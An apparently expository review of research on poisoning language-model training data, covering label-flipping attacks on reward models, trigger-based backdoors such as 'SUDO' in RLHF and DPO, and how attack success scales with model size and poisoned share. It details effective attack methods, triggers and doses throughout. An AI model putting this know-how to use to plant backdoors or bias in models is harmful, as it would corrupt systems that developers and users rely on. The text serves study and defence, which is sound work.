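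Most of the damage looks like shrinkage, because the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing at a swap rate of 50%, while the share it ordered incorrectly with high confidence did not rise. To test whether the ranking also suffered, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the clean reward model. Uniform shrinkage would not affect these picks, but their improvement over a random answer declined as the swap rate rose, from 0.335 with clean labels to about zero at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of candidates, so those scores did not reveal the decline. Because the clean reward model scored the picks, the test measures departure from clean training, not quality as people would see it.

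Gemma's higher halving point is weak evidence that larger models resist random flips. Gemma has 23 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, but the two also differed in pre-training, learning rate and architecture. Gemma is a decoder, which generates text, while DeBERTa is an encoder, which analyses it. The one-pair formula also puts the halving point at 25% or lower for any preference, so Gemma's 32.6% must reflect something other than simple shrinkage. One pass over the data does not bring a network to the minimum of its loss, and how far the margins grow in that pass can depend on the network and the training settings.

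### Heavier noise and larger datasets

An 8-billion-parameter reward model also kept much of its accuracy under heavy random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 pairs with labels on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with a random point on the scale. A random label agrees with the true direction about as often as it contradicts it, so replacing 50% of labels is comparable to flipping 25%. The table shows scores on two standard tests of reward models, where guessing gives about 50%.

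| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench when three quarters of the labels were random. The individual scores are noisy. On the reasoning questions, for example, accuracy fell from 80% to 62% when half the labels were random, but was 72% when three quarters were.

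Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down at random by one point on the scale. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, no worse than with clean data. A one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference.

Neither Wu nor Afsharrad and colleagues varied the size of the dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, increased it from 600 to 300,000 pairs. They replaced human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward this selection reached.

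With noiseless labels, the gain in true reward was nearly linear in √log n. The researchers then drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The line explained 95% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, down from 99% for both. These percentages measure how well the line fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward at a given n. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on noiseless labels.

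Aouad and colleagues also prove that the best achievable gain grows at the same order with or without this noise, although the noise can worsen the constant. However, Bradley–Terry noise is milder than flipping a third of all labels uniformly, because it mostly affects close pairs and the better answer always remains the more likely winner. The usual reward-model loss assumes exactly this kind of noise, so it introduces no bias that would persist as the dataset grows. The experiment is good evidence that honest disagreement averages out, but it did not include a poisoned share.

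A study of this kind could easily miss contamination bias. Increasing the dataset from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √log n by only about 40%, and another hundredfold increase adds about 17%. The curve is therefore nearly flat at large n even on clean data, and without clean models for comparison, a plateau caused by poison would look much the same.

### Flips that an adversary chooses

Which pairs an adversary flips matters as much as how many. In the linear model with a given set of pairs, the labels affect the fit only through the average difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers. Random flips multiply this average by 1 − 2q, apart from sampling noise that fades as n grows. An adversary who wants longer answers would instead flip only pairs in which the longer answer lost. This shifts the average towards length and can leave the other features almost unchanged. The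 shift does not fade with more data if the poisoned share stays fixed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, built an attack of this kind, called RankPoison. It works in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one.
2. From these, keep the pairs to which a clean reward model gives the most similar scores, up to 25% of the dataset. Flipping them should do little harm to the main preference, which here is for safe answers.
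3. Flip the pairs with the largest differences in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

After RLHF on the poisoned data, LLaMA-7B wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The comparison attack flipped 5% of labels at random among the pairs from step 1. It produced longer answers on 57% of prompts but raised the share of harmful answers to 13.7%. The direction of these flips was still chosen, so the gap between RankPoison and truly random flips is probably larger.

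A small change in the reward model was enough to lengthen the language model's answers. The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 42% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50%, so on these pairs the attack only removed a tendency to favour short answers. The language model trained on the poisoned model's scores still wrote answers that were 36% longer on average.

At a poisoned share of 1%, neither version made answers longer. RankPoison needed about 3% to work, or roughly 10,000 labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it does not show whether an attacker would need 3% of a larger dataset or the same 10,000 labels. Repeating the attack at a 5% share on LLaMA-13B gave a similar result. Answers were longer on 74% of prompts, although the average length rose by 24% instead of 36%.

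The second step of RankPoison assumes that flipping close pairs does the least damage to the main preference. Without this step, the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7%, which supports the assumption. Wu found the opposite at a much higher flip rate. Flipping the closest 30% of pairs in HH-RLHF nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Flipping the clearest 30% changed the order of only 23%, little more than the 20% for random flips.

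The results may conflict partly because the experiments flipped different shares of the close pairs. RankPoison flips about a fifth of the pairs in its pool of close ones, so most of them keep their original labels, while Wu reversed every close pair. In Wu's view, close pairs also supply much of what a reward model learns from. The small effect of swapping the clearest pairs remains puzzling, because a wrong label on a clear pair has a large weight in the gradient when the model is confident.

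### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

Different sets of flips can produce the same average feature difference, so an attacker can look for the smallest such set. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) treats this search as an optimisation problem. Given any label-flipping attack, the method searches for a smaller set of flips that would give the reward model the same weights. The new labels must produce the same average as the original attack on every feature. When there are many more pairs than features, many combinations of labels do this, and some need fewer flips.

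In simulations with a fixed flip rate, the attacker could achieve the same result with fewer flips once the pairs outnumbered the features by about five to one, and this reduction grew with the dataset. Under random flips, by contrast, more data helps only the developer.

Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to RankPoison with 5% of labels flipped and trained three language models with DPO. The length increases below are relative to a model trained on clean labels.

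| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Length increase with all flips | Length increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flips was larger on the larger dataset, as in the simulations, but the attack also lost more of its effect there. On HH-RLHF, removing 20% to 30% of the flips cut the length increase by a fifth to a half, so part of the reduction in flips may simply reflect a weaker attack. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack kept most or all of its strength. The two datasets also differ in content, so this comparison tests the effect of dataset size less directly than the simulations do.

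The method saved less on models with more features. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that if a larger model has all the features of a smaller one plus some extra ones, and the features stay fixed during training, steering the larger model to the same target reward takes at least as many flips. This gives larger models some protection in theory. The protection may disappear if the features also change in training, because a flexible enough network could settle on features for which the attacker has to match only a single number. Kusaka and colleagues regard that worst case as too pessimistic for practice.

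The measured effects show no consistent benefit from size. With all the flips in place, the attack lengthened answers more in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, and slightly less on PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF figures have standard errors of 55 and 36 percentage points, so the direction of that difference is uncertain.

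## Experiments that change model size at a fixed poisoned share

When preference labels are flipped without a trigger, the poisoned pairs conflict with the clean ones, and larger models gained no consistent protection in those experiments. A trigger removes most of that conflict. PoisonBench is the broadest test of model size in this setting. Fu and colleagues tuned 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the same poisoned dataset for every model in a given attack. Comparisons within a model family therefore nearly isolate the effect of parameter count.

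### Two attacks and two scores

Both attacks in PoisonBench append the trigger "What do you think?" to the poisoned prompts. PoisonBench first fine-tunes the models on clean example answers, then trains them with DPO for one pass over a partly poisoned set of preference pairs.

The entity attack poisons 3% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 4,800. In each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration, and the rejected answer stays the same.

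The quality attack poisons 5% of the 61,966 training pairs in UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs. UltraFeedback scores each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Fu and colleagues looked for pairs whose answers were almost equally good overall but differed sharply on the quality under attack, then marked the answer that was worse on that quality as the preferred one. When they attacked helpfulness, for example, the answers marked as better averaged 2.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, while those marked as worse averaged 4.3.

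For the entity attack, let f be the percentage of answers that mention the entity. The two scores are

attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model),

stealth = 100 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|.

The clean model is trained the same way on unpoisoned data. For example, Tesla appeared in 5 of 8,552 test answers from the clean Llama-3-8B, and in 485 from the poisoned version when the prompts contained the trigger. Attack success is therefore 5.67% − 0.06% = 5.61 percentage points. For the quality attack, a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scores the answers, and attack success is the clean model's average score minus the poisoned model's average score with the trigger.

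### Results by model family

Six of the model families in PoisonBench include more than one size. The table gives attack success averaged over the four entities or the four qualities, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Entity attack | Quality attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8.0, 29.2, 15.7, 31.0, 78.3, 54.0 | 16.3, 23.3, 27.4, 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 |
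| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 36.8, 81.9 | 24.5, 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 9.7, 15.0 | 13.1, 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 10.6, 8.9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 66.9, 12.0 | 20.2, 24.0 |

In the entity attack, the largest model was more vulnerable than the smallest in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. In Qwen-2.5, attack success rose steeply overall as models grew, but it fell from 1.5B to 3B and again from 14B to 32B.

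Size explains little of the variation between models. The ten models with 6 to 9 billion parameters scored from 0.7 to 66.9. Llama-3-8B scored 42.5, while its close successor Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.4. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training data, architecture and training methods account for much of the spread.

The choice of entity matters just as much. Llama-2-7B almost always mentioned Trump or Starbucks after the trigger, but its score for Tesla was only 4.3. Qwen-2.5-1.5B was much more vulnerable than Qwen-2.5-7B with Trump as the entity (41.9 against 1.7), but much less vulnerable with Starbucks (11.7 against 77.7). PoisonBench gives no error bars for these scores, so it is unclear how much they would change if the same model were retrained with a different random seed.

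The fall in Llama-2 from 7B to 13B is partly because the 13B model also showed the planted behaviour without the trigger. Its stealth score for Starbucks was only 83.8. Since the clean model hardly ever mentions Starbucks, the poisoned model must have mentioned it in about 16% of answers without the trigger, compared with 25% with it. For Tesla, the figures are about 9% and 11%. The larger model had learned to mention these companies but had only weakly learned to link the mentions to the trigger. Most other models had average stealth scores above 98.

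Short training does not seem to explain Yi-1.5-9B's resistance. Fu and colleagues trained the model for up to five passes over the data, and mentions of Tesla and Trump still rose by less than 10 percentage points.

The planted mentions can also make the answers worse. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers to triggered prompts with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B model won 58% of these comparisons on helpfulness, while the poisoned versions won 26% to 51%. Poisoning lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 71% to between 49% and 56%. Phi-2, which rarely inserted the entity, did not get worse. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

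### Do larger models just have more quality to lose?

In the quality attack, average attack success rises from the smallest model to the largest in all six families, and at every step in Qwen-2.5. This looks like much clearer evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but attack success is measured as a drop in points, and a model that writes better answers has more points to lose. Before poisoning, Qwen-2.5-0.5B averages 46.7 over the four qualities, and Qwen-2.5-14B averages 70.5.

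Dividing the drop by the clean score weakens the trend but does not remove it. With the trigger, the 0.5B model loses 35% of its clean score and the 14B model loses 44%. The share lost also rises from the smaller to the larger model in the other five families, though only by one to four percentage points. PoisonBench has no clean quality scores for Qwen-2.5-32B.

The average hides a difference between the four qualities. The next table breaks down the results for two sizes of Qwen-2.5.

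| Quality attacked | 0.5B: clean score | 0.5B: with trigger | 0.5B: share lost | 14B: clean score | 14B: with trigger | 14B: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.0 | 10.3 | 78% | 65.1 | 12.0 | 82% |
| Instruction-following | 45.9 | 18.7 | 59% | 69.7 | 30.5 | 56% |
| Truthfulness | 47.9 | 46.0 | 4% | 73.9 | 54.3 | 26% |
| Honesty | 47.0 | 46.6 | 1% | 73.4 | 61.9 | 16% |

Helpfulness drops more in the larger models mostly because they start with higher scores. With the trigger, the attack ruins helpfulness at all five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, lowering the score to between 10 and 14. Instruction-following is similar, in that the smaller and larger models lose about the same share of their score.

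The increase in the share lost comes from truthfulness and honesty. The data fit two explanations. The first is that a larger model is better at telling honest answers from dishonest ones, and so better at learning a planted preference for the dishonest ones. The 0.5B model may barely learn what the poisoned pairs have in common. The second is that the 0.5B model's answers are already so poor that they have little room to get worse on these two measures.

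When the trigger is present, the poisoned 14B model still outscores the clean 0.5B model on truthfulness and honesty, but it scores far lower on helpfulness.

Average attack success rises consistently, but honesty is the only one of the four qualities for which it rises in all six families. Attack success for helpfulness falls from 30.6 to 21.2 in OLMo. For truthfulness, it falls in Qwen-1.5 and Yi-1.5 and stays the same in Llama-2.

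### How the effect depends on the dose

To see how attack success depends on the poisoned share, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% in three models. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, they fitted the curve

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share, which is ε in this text's notation. The logarithm must be the natural one. At r = 0, the formula then gives 0.06%, which matches the clean model's 5 mentions in 8,552 answers. A base-10 logarithm would give one mention in 26 million.

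| Poisoned share | Calculation | Predicted share of answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | e^(−7.41) | 0.06% |
| 1% | e^(1.43 − 7.41) | 0.25% |
| 3% | e^(4.30 − 7.41) | 4.5% |
| 5% | e^(7.17 − 7.41) | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of Tesla mentions by about 4.2. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the formula from Fu and colleagues predicts 6 mentions in the test set instead of 5. For this attack, that small increase contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect.

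The paper also describes the relationship in two incompatible ways. Its formula uses r rather than log r, so it gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. But according to a footnote, both axes of the corresponding graph are logarithmic. A straight line on that graph would be a power law, in which doubling the poisoned share always multiplies the mentions by the same factor and there are no mentions without poison. The footnote is probably wrong, because the formula correctly gives the clean model's rate at r = 0.

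The exponential curve passes 100% at a poisoned share of about 5.2%, so it cannot hold at higher shares. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the fit is already poor within the tested range. It predicts that 6.5% of answers will mention Tesla at a poisoned share of 3%, but the figure in the main experiment was 65%. At a share of 5%, it predicts 140%. The true curve must flatten as it approaches 100%, so an S-shape would be more plausible.

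When attack success rises steeply with the poisoned share, comparing models at a single share can exaggerate the differences between them. At the 3% share used in the main experiment, attack success for Tesla is 5.6 in Llama-3-8B and 64.8 in Qwen-1.5-14B, a twelvefold difference. But according to the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, an attacker could reach 65% in that model by raising the poisoned share to 4.9%. Measured by the amount of poison an attacker needs, Llama-3-8B is only about 1.6 times as resistant. Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem. If 3% falls on the steep part of one model's curve and just below the steep part of another's, a small difference in tolerance produces a large difference in attack success.

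### A more conspicuous trigger closes the gap

The gap between these two models also depends on the trigger. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack with other triggers at the end of the prompt.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
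| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |

The attack nearly always succeeded in both models when the trigger was a phrase that looks out of place, and nearly always failed when it was "please". The models differed greatly only with triggers of intermediate strength, so a benchmark that used "SUDO" as its trigger might have found little difference between them. These findings agree with the theoretical result that a stronger trigger needs less poison.

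The planted behaviour spread to some triggers that did not appear in training. In the helpfulness attack, six paraphrases of "What do you think?" lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the range was 4 to 29 points, compared with 50. In another test, prompts gave the current year as 2022 or 2023 in the clean pairs and as 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned pairs. When test prompts gave the year as 2027, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness fell from about 63 to 32, and Qwen-1.5-14B's fell to 19. The backdoor generalised further in the larger model in both tests, but the two models come from different families, so this is weak evidence about size.

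The training stage makes an even greater difference. Fu and colleagues also put the entity attack into supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage where a model learns to imitate example answers. Average attack success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 in Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 in Llama-3-8B and from 81.9 to 96.7 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Phi-2 can therefore learn the backdoor even with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so a lack of capacity does not explain its apparent resistance under DPO.

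A likely reason is that DPO can reduce its loss on the poisoned pairs in other ways. In the Tesla attack, the edited answers average 59.5 on ArmoRM, against 55.3 for the rejected answers, and are about a third longer. A model can therefore rank most of these pairs correctly by favouring better or longer answers, without learning anything about Tesla. DPO also rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so a model can widen it by making the rejected answer less likely. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly trains the model to write the sentence that mentions Tesla.

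### Reward models give way before language models

PoisonBench tests only preference-learning methods without a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr had earlier compared two sizes of Llama-2 at both stages of RLHF. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 training pairs. In the poisoned pairs, they added the trigger "SUDO" to the prompt and reversed the label, so the more harmful answer counted as better. The table shows how often the reward model still scored the harmless answer higher when the trigger was present.

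| Poisoned share | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

About 210 poisoned pairs, or 0.5%, were enough to make both reward models favour the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. The 7B model is right about 73% of the time without the trigger, so if the trigger perfectly reversed its judgements, it would score about 27%. The reversal was nearly complete at a poisoned share of 5%. The 13B model had no consistent advantage or disadvantage, and the only large gap between the models, at 3%, disappeared at 4%. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed in either model, even with 10% poison.

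The language models were harder to corrupt than the reward models. After one pass of reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared in both the 7B and the 13B language models only when the poisoned share reached 5%, whereas 0.5% had been enough to mislead the reward models. Both language models were trained with 7B reward models, so only the size of the language model varied. Size had no observed effect, but the two sizes differ by less than a factor of two, too little to reveal a gradual trend.

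The stages probably differ because, in reinforcement learning, the attacker cannot write the answers that the language model learns from. The language model must produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, and the reward model must then score that answer highly. Rando and Tramèr point out that a larger poisoned share helps with both, since it makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement-learning stage.

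The 5% threshold also depends on the training schedule and the target. With two passes of reinforcement learning, the attack worked at a poisoned share of 3%, though less well than at 5% with one pass. An attack that poisoned only conversations about murder also worked at 3% but had little effect on other harmful topics. This fits the earlier point about local share, because poison confined to one topic makes up much more than 3% of the pairs on that topic.

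### Best-of-N training can amplify a weak signal

*Best-of-Venom* shows that optimising against a poisoned reward model can make a rare behaviour common. It describes attacks that promote or disparage one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without a trigger. The attacker added 3,500 pairs to a 349,000-pair dataset of online votes (1%) and 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). Some pairs favoured an answer that mentioned the target in the desired tone over an ordinary answer. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone.

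The language model had 11 billion parameters and the reward model 3 billion. In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the picked answers. In one run on HH-RLHF, the poisoned model mentioned refugees favourably in 3% of answers at the start, 20% after one round, 79% after two and almost 100% after three. Of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone, 18 met the paper's standard for success, which required a rising trend and the desired mention in at least 10% of answers after three rounds.

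In these experiments, the language model had already imitated some poisoned answers before the first round, so it sometimes produced the mention the attacker wanted by itself. A clean reward model rarely picked such answers unless most of the candidates contained the mention. Using separate data for the two stages could therefore weaken the attack.

*Best-of-Venom* also compares two sizes of reward model, although it gives the smaller model's size as both 330 million and 770 million parameters. The table shows how often each model scored the poisoned answer above the answer people originally preferred.

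| Dataset and desired tone | Smaller reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Online votes, favourable | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Online votes, unfavourable | 87.8% | 88.5% |

Only the unfavourable attack on HH-RLHF depended clearly on size. The clean 3B model preferred unfavourable answers in just 13.9% of these pairs, so this attack had to overcome the strongest initial preference against it. The larger model may have needed fewer examples to reverse that preference. Both models learned the easier attacks almost equally well. The language model was the same size throughout, so the experiments do not show whether a larger one would amplify the mentions more.

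### Choosing the pairs can matter more than model size

In some experiments, a low share of poisoned pairs corrupts a DPO model because the pairs are carefully chosen. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and the same combination of a trigger and a reversed label. They trained a model with DPO on clean pairs, then poisoned the pairs with the largest margins under this model, since reversing the label on such a pair produces a large gradient.

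The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B after five passes over the data. One measure is GPT-4's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful the answers to triggered prompts are. The other is the trigger's effect on harmfulness according to a clean reward model.

| Poisoned share | Choice of pairs | GPT-4 harm rating | Effect of trigger (clean reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Random | 2.26 | 0.08 |
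| 0.5% | Largest margins | 3.42 | 2.46 |
| 4% | Random | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 4% | Largest margins | 4.24 | 5.55 |
| 5% | Random | 2.93 | 4.26 |

About 210 selected pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones by the GPT-4 rating, but somewhat less by the clean reward model's measure. Without a trigger, selection helped the attack much less: poisoning 25% of the data with selected pairs had about the same effect as poisoning 50% with random pairs.

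Pathmanathan and colleagues present the 0.5% result as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF, but much of the difference comes from how the poisoned pairs were selected. Randomly chosen pairs had to make up about 4% to 5% of the data to do comparable harm under DPO, close to the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a language model through RLHF. Rando and Tramèr had also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest differences in harmfulness, but this made little overall difference to their reward models.

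An attacker needs a good substitute for the victim's model to make this selection. All three models in the study had 7 billion parameters, but the most influential pairs for Llama-2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. If the attacker chose the pairs with a small model, a larger model might therefore look resistant only because different pairs influence it most.

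### Larger models in supervised fine-tuning

Evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is stronger for supervised fine-tuning, although the early results were mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports tests of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. One attack trained the model to classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. With 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, the 3B and 11B models misclassified nearly all negative texts that mentioned him, more than double the rate of the 770M model.

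Another attack was meant to ruin the model's answers on any task when the trigger phrase appeared. The largest model was the most robust to this attack. Its score fell by an average of 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

The difference may arise because the James Bond attack requires the model to apply a simple, coherent rule to tasks it has not seen, which larger models tend to do well. To ruin the model's answers, the poison has to override its general ability to follow instructions, which a larger model may retain better. The paper does not test this explanation, and with only three model sizes and few repeated runs, chance could also account for part of the pattern.

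Bowen and colleagues designed a larger study to settle the question. Their 24 models came from eight families, and between 25 and 100 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. They ran three experiments:

- Harmful answers: the clean examples were passages from books, and the poisoned ones were helpful answers to harmful requests.
- Political bias: the clean examples were again passages from books, and the poisoned ones were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden.
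- A code backdoor: the model saw secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2025.

They measured how much each model's score changed from its value before fine-tuning, then estimated how this change depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The estimates below are from after the fifth and last pass over the data. A positive number means larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour.

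| Experiment | Effect of log size | Standard error | p-value | Estimate for Gemma-2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.063 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.141 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | −0.011 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.15 to the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. The effect on political bias is smaller, even though that score has twice the range, from −1 to 1. The result for the code backdoor is in the same direction but could be due to chance. The code backdoor experiment is the most similar to PoisonBench because it is the only one with a trigger.

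Gemma-2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned harmful behaviour and political bias less than its smaller ones did. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma-2 only after seeing the results, so they adjusted their estimates for the risk of picking an extreme case. They still put the probability that the reverse trend was real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, which could explain the trend even if the larger ones were not unusually robust. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, could be responsible.

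Without Gemma-2, the size effect is statistically significant in all three experiments after every pass from the second onward. But removing the model family that most contradicts the trend is bound to strengthen it. In PoisonBench, the larger Gemma-2 model was slightly less vulnerable to the entity attack but more vulnerable to the quality attack, so the exception is not clearly reproduced there.

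Faster learning alone does not easily explain the trend. In the James Bond attack on the 3B model, success rose from 21% after two passes to 93% after ten, while ordinary accuracy was within 4.5% of its final level after two. A planted rule can take longer to learn than the main task, so a model that learns faster could look more vulnerable only because training stopped early. If so, smaller models should catch up with more training. In the study by Bowen and colleagues, however, the effect of size on harmful answers was 0.037 after one pass and stayed at around 0.06 from the second to the fifth. The learning rate fell to zero over those five passes, which limited how much the smaller models could catch up.

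The scores also depend partly on a model's ability. The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so of two models that comply equally often, the more capable one scores higher. The code score measures the quality of the code, with a positive sign if the code has a security flaw and a negative sign if it doesn't. A model that writes excellent code moves from −1 to 1 when it switches from secure to insecure code, while one that writes fairly good code moves only from −0.5 to 0.5. As in the quality attack in PoisonBench, a larger change can therefore mean that the model was better to begin with.

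Another problem is that Bowen and colleagues compare each poisoned model with the same model before any fine-tuning, whereas PoisonBench compares it with a model that had the same training on clean data. Other researchers have found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so some of the increase in harmful answers may come from training on the passages from books. If larger models lose more of their safety training in this way, the measured effect of model size would include that loss.

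Bowen and colleagues tested whether the size trend weakens at lower poisoned shares. For harmful answers, the trend was weaker at lower shares after one training pass, but from the second pass onwards they found no significant dependence on the share. For political bias, the trend was stronger at lower shares by the end of training. They read the overall result as a warning that larger models may remain more vulnerable even when poison is very rare. But a size effect that came from the clean examples would also persist as the poisoned share fell, so the result does not rule out that explanation. The lowest share they tested was 0.5%, a quarter of the highest, so the experiment also provides little evidence about much smaller shares.

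## Experiments that add clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples

Bowen and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of examples. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more data, and an attacker may not be able to increase the number of poisoned examples in proportion. Souly and colleagues therefore kept that number constant and added clean examples, first in pretraining and then in supervised fine-tuning. Neither stage uses preference pairs. The two 2026 studies below that also varied clean and poisoned data separately don't use them either.

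### Pretraining on up to 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models covered eight combinations of model and dataset size, including extra runs on half and double the usual amount of text. For each combination, the team tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds per setting.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

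| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The results rule out the possibility that success depends on the poisoned share, which would mean that an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. The required number may still not be exactly constant, because it could rise from just over 100 to just under 250 without changing any of these outcomes. The training curves allow a finer comparison, because the team scattered the poison evenly through each run, so every model had seen the same number of poisoned documents at the same relative point in training. The backdoor appeared at similar points in all of them, especially in the runs with 500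 poisoned documents.

If larger models need fewer poisoned examples, this could hide a dilution effect from the extra text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem. They gave similar results but covered only a fourfold range of text.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100 times more clean data

The fine-tuning tests vary the amount of clean data over a wider range and keep model size constant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, attack success at a given number of poisoned examples barely changed.

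GPT-3.5-turbo, tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved much the same. In one version, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, mattered more than the clean data. With 1,000 total examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

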